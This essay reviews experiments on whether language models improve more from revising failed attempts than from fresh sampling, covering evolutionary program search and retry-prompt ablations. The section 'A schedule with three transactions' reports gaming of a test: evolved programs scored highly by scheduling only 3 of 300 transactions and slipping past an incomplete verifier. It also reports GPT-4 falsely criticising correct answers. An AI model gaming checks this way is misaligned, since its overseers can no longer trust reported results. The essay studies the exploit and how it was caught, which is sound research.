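ARC-AGI is a collection of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In a June 2024 post titled *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported solving 50% of a public set of these puzzles. The model wrote about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle. Greenblatt then showed it what the 12 most promising programs produced on the example grids and had it write about 3,000 revisions. The answer came from programs that reproduced every example.

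The 50% result came from combining a very large number of fresh attempts with one round of feedback. The 3,000 revisions also gave the model 3,000 more chances to produce a correct program. If one fresh program in 5,000 solved a certain puzzle, the chance of getting at least one correct program would rise from 63% with 5,000 programs to 80% with 8,000, even without feedback.

Leading reasoning models have since passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test. They can revise their ideas within a single chain of thought, so their scores do not separate the effect of revision from that of fresh attempts either.

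### Three fresh attempts on NP-hard problems

Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025) state the claim most strongly in *Rethinking the Unsolvable*, where they report large gains on problems with earlier success rates below 5%. They used 100 hard instances of each of four tasks. In vertex cover, the model picks a limited number of points in a network so that every line touches at least one of them. In three-dimensional matching, it picks triples that do not overlap. The other two tasks were planning a ten-city trip and a series of meetings.

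In Xia and colleagues' method, which they call in-context search, the prompt contains a worked example of a search on a different problem, not the model's own failed attempts. In the trip-planning example, the search starts in Riga, abandons it because each of the five onward flights conflicts with an appointment, and starts again from Edinburgh. The researchers compared this depth-first example with a "greedy" example that shows only successful steps, and with plain pairs of problems and solutions. They also varied how the model produced its answer: one attempt, the best of three fresh attempts, revision with Self-Refine, or thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

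The table shows how many of the 100 instances Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved.

| Task | Plain examples, best of three | Depth-first example, best of three | Depth-first example, Self-Refine | Plain examples, thinking | Greedy example, thinking | Depth-first example, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 21 | 31 |
| 3D matching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Trip planning | 0 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 40 |
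| Meeting planning | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |

The model saw its own earlier attempt only in the Self-Refine condition, which did no better than three fresh attempts. The large gains came from combining a worked example with thinking mode. The second model, Qwen3 235B, followed the same pattern on trip planning, rising from 0 to 30, but solved almost nothing on the two abstract tasks.

Three fresh attempts are also far too few to call a problem unsolvable. The 300 failures across 100 instances suggest that *p*, the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds, averaged below about 1%. But with a *p* of 0.5%, a thousand attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer. Thinking mode may also use many times as many tokens as a plain attempt, and Xia and colleagues did not run extra fresh attempts to match.

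Still, with thinking mode on, the depth-first example beat the greedy one on all four tasks. Seeing how a search abandons a bad branch may have taught the model to do the same. But the depth-first example is also longer and spells out more of the constraints, so the abandoned branches may not be what helped.

Xia and colleagues also prove that a model prompted in this way can solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, with a reasoning trace of manageable length. That length includes only the tokens on the successful path. They concede that finding this path may take exponentially many tokens, so the theorem places no useful limit on the number of failures along the way.

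### Competition problems that survived 128 attempts

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used a much larger fresh baseline in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*. They gave an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. A majority vote over 128 fresh attempts produced the wrong answer on nine problems, which they call "unsolvable" for the model.

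They then ran 64 separate chains on each problem. In every round of a chain, the model checked its current solution, wrote a short report and used both to write a new solution. It saw only the latest attempt and had no outside checker. They ran the chains for up to 80 rounds and took the final answer by majority vote over the last ten solutions of all 64 chains.

| Problem | Correct among fresh attempts | Correct after the feedback rounds | Final vote |
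|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon (2024) | 18.1% | 80.2% | Right |
| Tangent circles (2024) | 6.3% | 65.3% | Right |
| Rectangles in a 12-gon (2024) | 0.6% | 0.2% | Wrong |
| Intersecting graphs (2024) | 0% | 0% | Wrong |
| Sequence of fractions (2025) | 7.5% | 40.2% | Right |
| Regions of a disk (2025) | 7.5% | 20.0% | Right |
| Minimum of a function (2025) | 3.8% | 6.3% | Wrong |
| Sums of cubes (2025) | 0.6% | 0% | Wrong |
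| Pentagon (2025) | 0% | 25.2% | Right |

The vote was right on five of the nine problems, but on four of those five the model had already found the correct answer in 6% to 18% of its fresh attempts. It had failed only because a wrong answer was more common. A verifier that could recognise the correct answer would have solved these four without any feedback. For them, the experiment shows that repeated revision can make a correct answer common enough to win a vote, which is useful, but not that it can solve problems the model could not solve cold.

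The remaining problem, the pentagon, gives the sides and two angles of a five-sided figure and asks for the smallest possible sum of distances from one point to its five corners. No fresh attempt got it right. (There may have been 160 attempts, since the rates in the table are multiples of 1/160 rather than 1/128.) Even 128 failures would put *p* below about 2.3%, yet a quarter of the final solutions were correct. The accuracy of a single answer therefore did rise, though it is less clear why.

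The chains and the fresh attempts used very different amounts of compute. A full chain of 80 rounds takes 161 calls to the model, one for the first solution and two for each round, so 64 full chains take about 10,300. Liu and colleagues say the process uses about ten million tokens, which is what a single chain would use if every call ran to its maximum length. At that length, all 128 fresh attempts together would use about eight million, so one chain may have used more tokens than the entire baseline.

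Extra draws could explain the whole gain if the model tends to keep a correct answer once it has one. Suppose that *p* was 0.4% and that each revision was no better than a fresh attempt. There would then be a 60% chance that all 128 fresh attempts fail. If the model never abandoned a correct answer, about 26% of the chains would be right after 75 rounds, close to the 25.2% that the researchers measured. The model sometimes abandons correct answers, so its revisions probably succeeded somewhat more often than this. Liu and colleagues' theory doesn't require revisions to beat fresh attempts. If a wrong solution becomes right with probability *a* in each round and a right one becomes wrong with probability *b*, the share of correct solutions settles at *a*/(*a* + *b*), however small both numbers are. With *a* at 1% and *b* at 3%, it settles at 25%, which can still win a vote when the wrong answers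 differ from one another.

The written record contains some evidence that the failed attempts helped. In one round, the model's solution put the minimum at 38 + 21√3, or about 74.37. A numerical check of that solution put the true minimum at about 70.91, and the next solution gave the correct value, 38 + 19√3. The 38 came from a fact about the pentagon that the failed attempt had used, and the check gave the model a target for the other term. This looks like inference from a failure, but it did not produce a sound argument. In another of the rounds shown, the model wrote that no point in the pentagon reaches this value, then gave it as the minimum anyway. Liu and colleagues picked these rounds by hand, so we can't tell from them how often the record helped in this way.

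The researchers compared their method with a loop that accepts a solution after five successful checks in a row and gives up after ten failed ones. The loop solved two of the nine problems. They attribute this to its stopping rules, which ended some chains too early and accepted a wrong answer in another. This is consistent with persistence explaining much of the method's success. A direct test would replace each revision with a fresh attempt and let the model choose between its old answer and the new one. If the share of correct pentagon answers still reached 25%, the failed attempts had contributed nothing.

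### Five attempts with feedback and five without

*Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (Guo and Bereyhi, 2026) measures how feedback changes the size of problem a model can handle. The researchers tested OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on problems such as dividing a power budget among radio channels to send as much data as possible. Exact methods solve these problems in milliseconds, so the models' answers can always be compared with the correct ones. An answer is valid if it has the right format, contains one number for each channel and stays within the budget. For each number of channels, the researchers generated 30 instances and compared a single attempt with up to five attempts in one conversation. After an invalid answer, they told the model what was wrong, for example that its total was over budget. After a valid but imperfect answer, they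 gave the model its score and asked it to do better.

On the main task, with one attempt per instance, o4-mini gave valid answers to about half the instances with 90 channels. With up to five attempts, its success rate stayed above half through 130 channels. Gemini's success rate with one attempt stayed above half through 170 channels and above a third through 400. With up to five attempts, Gemini solved more than 90% of the instances with 200 channels.

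Guo and Bereyhi don't describe a condition with five fresh attempts, which might have matched Gemini's result at 200 channels. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of being valid, five independent attempts include a valid one 87% of the time, and a 37% chance per attempt raises that to 90%. o4-mini would need only a 13% chance per attempt to succeed on half the instances in five attempts. These figures overstate how well fresh attempts would do if some instances are much harder than others, but random instances of the same size probably don't differ greatly in difficulty.

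The same objection applies to optimal answers. Gemini found none in a single attempt with 190 or more channels. But after thirty failures at one size, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10% per attempt, which would give about a 40% chance of at least one success in five attempts.

Even so, feedback probably did help with some of these errors. In one case with 150 channels, o4-mini followed the pattern of the optimal solution closely but allocated 60.45 units of power from a budget of 60. A message that gives the excess makes this easy to fix, while a fresh attempt may repeat the same kind of mistake. But the answer was already nearly right apart from careless arithmetic, so success after such a message is little evidence that feedback helps a model find an approach it had missed.

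*InteractBench* (2026) includes the missing control, but for a different kind of task. In its programming problems, the program has to uncover hidden information by exchanging messages with a judge. After each failed attempt, the model received the results of running its program and revised it, for up to five rounds. The stronger models improved on their single-attempt scores, but five rounds of revision still solved fewer problems than five independent attempts. Revision reduced the number of programs that failed to compile or broke the rules for exchanging messages, much as it may have reduced the budget errors in Guo and Bereyhi's study. For most of the models, fresh attempts did slightly better when the prompt included one solved example.

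In Verma's experiment, fresh retries beat feedback as clearly with 3 billion parameters as with 1.5 billion. With 7 billion, the best feedback condition, in which the model also wrote a reflection on its error, scored 0.8 points higher than fresh retries. The difference was not statistically significant, and reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens. In experiments by Yen and colleagues, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with feedback than with as many fresh attempts, so feedback can be more efficient for some models and tasks. These comparisons don't show that feedback gives a model a new ability, because a problem that five fresh attempts fail to solve may still have a *p* as high as 45%.

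A failure to find a difference also needs careful interpretation. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), which compares feedback with plain retrying in formal theorem proving, uses a sensible rule. If the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, the result establishes neither a benefit nor equality. Two methods count as equivalent only if the 90% interval lies entirely within five percentage points of zero. Under this rule, Verma's tie at 7 billion parameters does not by itself show that feedback is useless to a model of that size.

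## Does revising earlier programs beat writing new ones at equal cost?

Five or eight attempts are too few to show whether feedback is worthwhile in a long search. Evolutionary program search is a better test because it repeats the cycle of attempt and feedback hundreds or thousands of times. The model writes programs that construct or search for the answer, and a verifier scores what they produce.

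### Select, edit, run, store

One standard test problem asks for 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1. The circles may differ in size but must not overlap, and the score is the sum of their radii. Twenty-five equal circles in a five-by-five grid score 2.5, and a small circle in one of the gaps raises this to 2.541. The best known packings score about 2.636. An evolutionary search for a better packing repeats five steps:

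1. It selects an earlier program to improve, called the parent, and a few others as inspiration, favouring high scores but keeping some variety.
2. It puts these programs in a prompt, together with their scores and a description of the problem.
3. The model replies with a change to the parent, such as a different starting arrangement or a better optimiser.
4. The verifier runs the edited program, checks that no circles overlap, and adds up the radii.
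5. The new program and its score go into a database, from which the next round selects.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, the first well-known system of this kind. FunSearch showed small models two earlier programs at a time, let them rewrite a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines, and needed millions of samples. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor at Google DeepMind, which uses stronger models to edit whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. It also beat the best construction then known on about 20% of more than 50 mathematical problems.

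Every program in the database is a failed attempt in the sense that it scores lower than the researchers want. But an edited program keeps every part of its parent that the model doesn't change. On many mathematical problems, each new AlphaEvolve program also starts from the best construction found so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Such a search can build on earlier work even if the model learns nothing from earlier failures.

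### The developers' own ablations

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* includes an ablation on a combinatorics problem where the goal was to find a set of vectors of the maximum size, 3,003. The full system, which put two earlier programs in each prompt, reached that size in two of five runs of about 2.5 million programs each. With one earlier program per prompt, one run in five succeeded, and with only the initial program in every prompt, none did. The difference between two successes and none is weak evidence, because if the two methods were equally good, both successes would still go to the full system 22% of the time. The average size of the largest set found in each run is more informative, and it was also clearly lower when prompts contained only the initial program.

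Novikov and colleagues ran similar tests on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In one ablation, the model received the same initial program every time. In another, it still received earlier programs but no background material about the problem, such as instructions and equations. Both changes worsened the results on both problems, averaged over three runs. Building on earlier programs and providing background material therefore each helped, at least on these problems and by the developers' own measure of cost.

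That measure was a fraction of the compute budget, whereas the FunSearch ablation counted programs. *CodeEvolve* (2025) counts evaluations in its ablation. On the 26-circle problem, a basic evolutionary loop needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full CodeEvolve system to reach the same score. None of these comparisons is explicitly in tokens, and including earlier programs in a prompt uses more tokens. The difference was probably modest for FunSearch's short functions, but it can be large for files of several hundred lines.

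### What a revision costs in tokens

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared revising earlier programs with writing new ones. They ran three versions of the evolutionary loop (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) 40 times each on each of five tasks with GPT-5-mini, for a total of 600 runs of 200 rounds each. For each task, they also sampled 8,000 new programs from a prompt containing only the task description.

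The two mathematical tasks were the circle packing and the Heilbronn triangle problem, where the solver places points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The three practical tasks were scheduling work on language-model servers (PRISM), planning cheap data broadcasts (Cloudcast), and ordering transactions so that they finish sooner.

A fresh program took between 4,100 and 6,000 tokens, and a revision took between 16,000 and 39,000. On average, a revision took 5.7 times as many tokens. Revisions take more because the prompt includes the parent program and part of the archive, both of which grow during a run, and because the system sometimes has to call the model more than once to get a usable program. On circle packing, 30 million tokens are enough for about 1,070 revisions or 4,900 fresh programs.

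To compare the methods at equal token budgets, Oved and colleagues recorded the best score each run had reached after each number of tokens. For each budget, they calculated the expected best score from one run, from two runs with half the tokens each, and so on, and kept the highest. They divided that score by the expected best score among as many new programs as the model could write with the same number of tokens. The table gives the range of this ratio across the three versions of the loop, excluding invalid programs.

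| Task | Tokens per revision ÷ tokens per fresh program | Evolution's lead at equal numbers of programs | Lead at equal tokens | Lead at equal tokens with another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 6.0 | 31–33% | 23–28% | 17–26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 2–6% | −1% to 5% | 53–59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 2–4% | 1–4% | 1–7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
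| Transactions | 7.2 | 3–4% | 2–4% | 15–25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 6–15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5-mini, evolution's lead over writing fresh programs was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings of task and method, including one where fresh programs did slightly better. The three larger leads were all on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues suggest that editing a good program keeps improving results on that problem, while on the other tasks a fresh program is almost as good and much cheaper.

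They also conclude that the reported advantage of evolution often comes from how the budget is counted. Their figures support a weaker claim, since counting tokens instead of programs lowered the average lead only from 9% to 7%. Most of the small leads were therefore already small before the correction. The correction had little effect because generating more new programs added little. The last doubling of their number raised the best score by 0.00% on circle packing, about 0.4% on both PRISM and transactions, 1.4% on Heilbronn and 3.6% on Cloudcast.

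Oved and colleagues' main caveat is that the comparison favours fresh sampling because it ends early. The 8,000 fresh programs run out at 28 to 48 million tokens, which covers only about a fifth of the logged evolutionary work. At that point the evolutionary scores were still rising, while fresh sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks, so they call their margins lower bounds.

The choice of model can matter more than whether programs or tokens are held equal. Changing the model to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised evolution's lead on Cloudcast from almost nothing to more than 50%, so the size of the lead doesn't depend on the task alone, although Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated the earlier pattern on the two mathematical tasks. With Gemini, evolution's average lead on the three practical tasks was 30% at equal tokens and 31% at equal numbers of programs, so the choice of unit again made little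 difference.

### A schedule with three transactions

Before Oved and colleagues checked the winning programs, the largest lead in their data was on the transaction task. AdaEvolve's best score there was five times that of the fresh programs, but the program that earned that score had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions.

The same group had described this exploit a month earlier in *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). The score is 1,000,000 / (1 + t), where t is the time at which the last transactions finish. A program that scheduled every transaction finished at time 227 and scored 4,386. The exploit scheduled only one transaction from each of three workloads of 100, finished at time 46 and scored 21,277. The verifier checked that each schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions in it, but not that it included every transaction. An OpenEvolve program exploited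 the same gap less obviously, by dropping about 45 transactions from one workload and completing the other two.

When Oved and colleagues re-ran the programs and required complete schedules, AdaEvolve's fivefold lead fell to 2%. This changed the comparison far more than token accounting did. On Cloudcast, they found plans that contained incorrect transfer prices, and removing one cut EvoX's lead from 8% to 5%. On PRISM, the best program in 22 of 120 runs served only about 2% of the requests, but a check on the success rate had already excluded those programs. The two mathematical verifiers, which check the finished construction, had accepted no invalid results.

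A loop that feeds scores back to the model depends on a sound verifier even more than repeated sampling does. Both can produce a program that cheats, but an evolutionary search then shows that program to the model as an example of success, while in repeated sampling it doesn't affect later samples. In the worst run on the transaction task, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the exploit, and over a third of all candidates got the same score.

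### Long runs, many runs and simpler methods

A researcher who can generate 800 programs can make four runs of 200 rounds or forty runs of 20. If revising always beat starting again, the longest runs would always be best. *Evolution or Illusion?* reports the best division for nine pairings of practical task and method. In six of them, the best division used runs of more than 110 rounds. Shorter runs did better in the other three, although one of these was AdaEvolve on the transaction task, where the study had left the exploit in the scores. The best division could also differ sharply between methods on the same task. On PRISM, it was 4 runs of 196 rounds for EvoX but 36 runs of 22 rounds for OpenEvolve. Counting programs understates the compute that long runs use, because later prompts are longer.

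The number of runs can change which method wins. On Cloudcast, Oved and colleagues found that EvoX ranked last of the three methods by the expected result of a single run, but first by the best of forty runs. Researchers usually compare such systems on one to three runs, which makes published rankings unreliable.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method $20 per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, using Gemini 2.5 models throughout. A budget in dollars reflects both the number of tokens and the price of the model. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, with two much simpler methods. The first was independent sampling. In the second, sequential conditioned sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, then sees a random selection of those that ran, regardless of score, before writing the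 next batch.

The sequential method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so this comparison is rough. But much of ShinkaEvolve's procedure for choosing which programs to show the model seems to have added little on these problems.

The two simple methods differ mainly in whether the model sees earlier programs, so comparing them isolates the effect of revision better. Revision has an advantage here too, but it is not reliable. On the nine mathematical problems, the sequential method did better on four, worse on two and equally well on three. Earlier programs again helped on the Heilbronn problem, where the sequential method scored 0.0365 against 0.0334. In ten machine-learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each, the sequential method did better in seven.

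How people set up the problem could matter more than which method they used. On one problem in Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482. The prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three without them. If two systems use different prompts, a difference in their results may therefore come from knowledge in the prompts rather than from the search method.

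### Hill Sampling

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, reduced the loop to its minimum. Their method remembers a single program, the incumbent, and has no archive or inspiration programs. In each round, the model writes *N* separate edits of the incumbent, and the verifier runs each edit once. Let *x*ₜ be the incumbent in round *t* and *r*ₜ its score, and let *y* be the best of the new edits, with score *s*. The update rule is

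(*x*ₜ₊₁, *r*ₜ₊₁) = (*y*, *s*) if *s* ≥ *r*ₜ, and (*x*ₜ, *r*ₜ) otherwise.

Suppose the incumbent scores 2.60, and of three edits, one scores 2.55, one scores 2.61 and one crashes. The program that scored 2.61 becomes the incumbent, and the model never sees the other two. If every edit in the next round scores less than 2.61, the incumbent stays. An edit with an equal score replaces it, which adds some variety.

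Beck and colleagues tested the method on three problems, with a different open-weight model for each. The table shows their best results with *N* = 512.

| Problem | Better score | Hill Sampling | AlphaEvolve | Best earlier published result | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.6359831 | 2.6358628 | 2.6359831 | 7,168 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1584 | 1.21 | 1,024 |
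| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380898 | 0.380923 | 0.380876 | 35,840 |

The circle packing run took under five hours on eight GPUs. Its score is higher than the earlier published result, but the two are equal when rounded to seven decimals.

The comparison with repeated sampling is more relevant to the value of revision, because in repeated sampling the model always edited the original program and never saw an improved one. Over three runs per method, Hill Sampling was clearly better on circle packing. It was also the strongest method on the Erdős problem, although repeated sampling had a high average there and trailed mainly in its best single run. On sums and differences, the methods did not differ significantly.

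Beck and colleagues gave each method the same number of completions, not the same number of tokens. This is probably less unfair to fresh attempts than Oved and colleagues' comparison, which used equal numbers of programs. Both of Beck and colleagues' prompts contain one program, so they differ in length only if the incumbent has grown longer than the original. Still, without token counts, we don't know how large the advantage is when both methods use the same number of tokens.

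On the Erdős problem, they also tried more elaborate versions that showed the model several good programs, deliberately varied ones, or the output of the last program. None did significantly better than plain Hill Sampling, and most did worse. With the same number of completions, updating the incumbent one-eighth as often did not hurt results on this problem. The benefit seems to come mostly from starting each edit from a good program rather than from a long history of failures.

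Starting from an earlier program can also trap a search. For sums and differences, the initial program searched only whole numbers below 250, but the best known solutions are sparse sets that reach into the millions. Hill Sampling found its best score in the second round and did not improve on it. In a separate run, Beck and colleagues removed the initial program, switched to another model and told it that good solutions were sparse. The score rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's, but they made all three changes at once, so it is unclear which one helped. Gideoni and colleagues' results on the same problem are consistent with a trap, because independent sampling scored 1.1237 and beat both methods that built on earlier programs.

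### Small margins and distant decimals

On circle packing with GPT-5-mini, evolution scored only 1 to 4% higher than fresh sampling when both used the same number of tokens. But a percentage of the score is a poor measure of progress on this problem, because a plain grid with one extra circle already earns 96% of the best known score. Any improvement on that grid so far falls within the last 4%, and researchers compete over records that differ in the eighth decimal place.

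Oved and colleagues' ratios imply that GPT-5-mini's new programs levelled off at around 2.53 or 2.54, roughly the score of that grid. The best of forty EvoX runs reached 2.636. A 4% lead can therefore be the full difference between an obvious arrangement and the best one known. By comparison, AlphaEvolve improved the earlier record by less than 0.1%, from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

A stronger model can cover most of this distance without seeing earlier programs. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632 by independent sampling, which is still below the record that stood before AlphaEvolve. Their sequential method reached 2.6359 for the same $20. In this case, revision provided the last tenth of a percent, which is negligible unless the goal is to set a record.

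Beck and colleagues' packing beats the best earlier published one by less than one part in 100 million. Programs whose results are this close have almost certainly found the same arrangement and computed it with different precision. Beck and colleagues warn that at this level, even the order of arithmetic operations can decide whether a packing counts as valid. A packing posted online while they were writing beat theirs by about 10⁻¹⁵ after its circles were shrunk enough to pass their verifier. A record set by such a small margin is little evidence that one search method is better than another.

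### What the later rounds add

If revision works by building on earlier attempts, later rounds should keep producing gains. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) tested this on four machine-learning tasks, such as choosing the settings for training a small classifier. In each round, Claude Opus 4.6 read diagnostics from the current version and proposed a change, which the system kept only if the score improved. On all four tasks, the first round produced most of the gain. In fine-tuning a small language model, the first round added 3.9 to 4.5 percentage points and the second added 0.3 to 0.5, after which progress stopped.

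Li attributes this to what the model already knew. In two of three runs on an image-classification task, the model chose the same values for all 16 settings, which looks more like recalling standard advice than learning from the record. Li also tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse version to escape a dead end, and a variant with three proposals in parallel. Neither beat the simple rule, although both used at least twice as many evaluations.

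These were familiar problems with at most 16 settings to choose, and each condition had only three runs. The model had also seen how the starting version performed before the first round, so that round was not a cold attempt. Later rounds may well contribute more on a problem where the model has no standard advice to recall.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined longer searches in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* They collected 121 runs of 100 rounds each, from four evolutionary systems and five models, on mathematical problems and programming contests. On the mathematical problems, the median run reached its best score about three quarters of the way through. But it typically took only six successive edits to get from the initial program to the best one, and only four in the programming contests, so most of the programs generated were not among the steps that led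 to the best one.

The searches also repeated discarded work. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same chain of programs, usually about five rounds before. The share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of this repetition may be harmless, since almost any rewrite of a program restores a few common lines. But a search that learned efficiently from its failures should repeat itself less as the record of attempts grew.

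To see how much luck a breakthrough involved, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs that had each set a new best score and gave a model the exact prompt that had produced each one, ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the median new program scored 76% as high as the original. They conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible from the context. The figure is hard to interpret because it compares total scores, not improvements, so a program that only matched its parent could also reach 76% or more.

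In their most important test, they checked whether later rounds find new ideas or only better numbers. They took single programs from the middle of various mathematical runs, left the structure unchanged, and used an ordinary optimiser to adjust the numerical constants, such as step sizes, with 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of 36 programs. They compared the tuned program with the final best score of the whole evolutionary run in 15 cases, and it matched or beat that score in 13 of them.

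Tuning constants helped most on the Heilbronn triangle problem, where evolution also had its clearest advantage over fresh programs. One run reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, but tuning a program from the middle of that run raised the program's score to 0.886. Part of evolution's lead on this problem may therefore come from adjusting constants, which doesn't require a language model to read its earlier attempts. Tuning the best fresh programs in the same way and comparing them with evolution at equal cost would test this directly.

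## Which part of the context produces the improvement?

An evolutionary system puts earlier programs, their scores and background material into one prompt, so even if its programs clearly beat those written from scratch, the comparison doesn't show which of these helped. The parts of a short retry prompt are easier to test separately. It usually contains an instruction to try again, the failed attempt, a verdict, and perhaps an error message or a critique. Researchers can hold the number of attempts fixed, remove or falsify one part, and see whether the success rate changes.

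### True, false and empty criticism in graph colouring

Stechly and colleagues ran an early ablation of this kind on GPT-4. After each failed colouring, GPT-4 received only a verdict, the first faulty line, a list of all faulty lines, or its own criticism of the colouring. A program produced the first three, so they were always correct. For comparison, the researchers drew 15 fresh colourings of each graph and counted the graph as solved if any of them was correct.

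| What GPT-4 received | Who decided when to stop | Graphs solved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One fresh attempt | – | 16 |
| Bare verdict, up to 15 times | Program | about 40 |
| First faulty line, up to 15 times | Program | about 40 |
| All faulty lines, up to 15 times | Program | about 40 |
| Its own criticism, up to 15 times | GPT-4 | 1 |
| Its own criticism, up to 15 times | Program | 40 |
| Nothing, in 15 fresh attempts | Program | 40 |

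GPT-4's own criticism was mostly false. Forty of its chains contained a correct colouring, and in 39 of them GPT-4 then claimed a fault that didn't exist. When a program stopped the chain at the first correct colouring, false criticism worked as well as true criticism, and neither worked better than fresh attempts. Stechly and colleagues conclude that a correct colouring was often among the likely completions of the prompt, and that the program only had to recognise it.

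GPT-4 changed its answers in response to the feedback, but the changes did not make them better overall. When the message named one faulty line, GPT-4 gave that line's two ends different colours 94% of the time. It did so equally often when the researchers deliberately named a line that had no fault.

The chains ran at temperature 0, with almost no randomness, and the 15 fresh attempts ran at temperature 1. The changing context probably gave the chains the variety that randomness gave the fresh attempts. With only 100 graphs, the comparison could also have missed a real difference of ten points. But if every graph had had a 16% chance of being solved on each attempt, 15 attempts would have solved 93% of them. Many graphs must have been much harder than that, and useful feedback should have made a difference on those.

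Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, made a similar comparison with reasoning models on 167 programming problems. When the models saw only their programs' errors on the public tests, revision did worse than the same number of fresh attempts. When they also saw errors from the hidden tests, revision matched fresh attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. So the content of the feedback may matter more for these models than it did for GPT-4. But the fuller feedback also allowed more attempts, because a chain with only public tests ends once a program passes them, even if the program is wrong.

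Gu and colleagues also tested whether prompt length alone reduces accuracy. They put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of each problem, and Gemini's accuracy stayed between 61% and 63%. When the context contained more earlier solutions, a single new answer was more likely to be correct, but a batch of new answers solved fewer problems than a batch generated without earlier solutions. This can happen if the earlier solutions make the new answers too similar to one another.

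Reasoning models may benefit more from repeated feedback than other models. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept solving more problems over several rounds of execution feedback, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini levelled off after one or two. Comparing the models doesn't show how much of the steady improvement came from the feedback rather than the extra attempts.

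### Replacing the error message with a false one

The equivalent of a medical placebo is an error message of the same kind as the real one that contains no true information about the attempt.

Verma used a bare notice of failure as the placebo. Adding the real test output to the notice raised the success rate by 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points for the three sizes of Qwen model, and none of these differences was significant. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found a clearer effect with a placebo closer in form to the real message. The experiment used 290 pairings of a small code model with a programming task that it had failed eight times. Given four more attempts at each task, the models solved 8 when they saw only their failed code, 11 when they also saw generic bullet points, and 26 when the bullet points gave the real test results. Fresh attempts also solved 26. The real test results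 therefore helped only enough to make up for the harm from showing the failed code. In a small separate sample, the generic bullet points did better than the real results, so even this finding is uncertain.

*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* tests the parts of the prompt separately and more thoroughly. The models had to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. For each theorem, the researchers held one failed proof constant and gave each model four attempts per condition. The table shows how many theorems Qwen3.6-27B and the specialised DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved at least once. The false errors came from other problems but were similar to the real ones in type and length.

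| What the prompt added to the theorem | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| The instruction and a notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| Both, with another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |
| Both, with the model's own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Both, with its own failed proof and a false error | 27 | 12 |
| Both, with its own failed proof and the true error | 40 | 12 |
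| Both, with a false error and no proof | 47 | 32 |
| Both, with the true error and no proof | 41 | 30 |

When the prompt included the failed proof, the true error message more than doubled Qwen's successes, and a false one had a much smaller effect. Without the failed proof, the true message was no better than a false one. The error message therefore mostly undid the damage from the failed proof, as in İşcan's experiment. No kind of feedback clearly beat the plain instruction.

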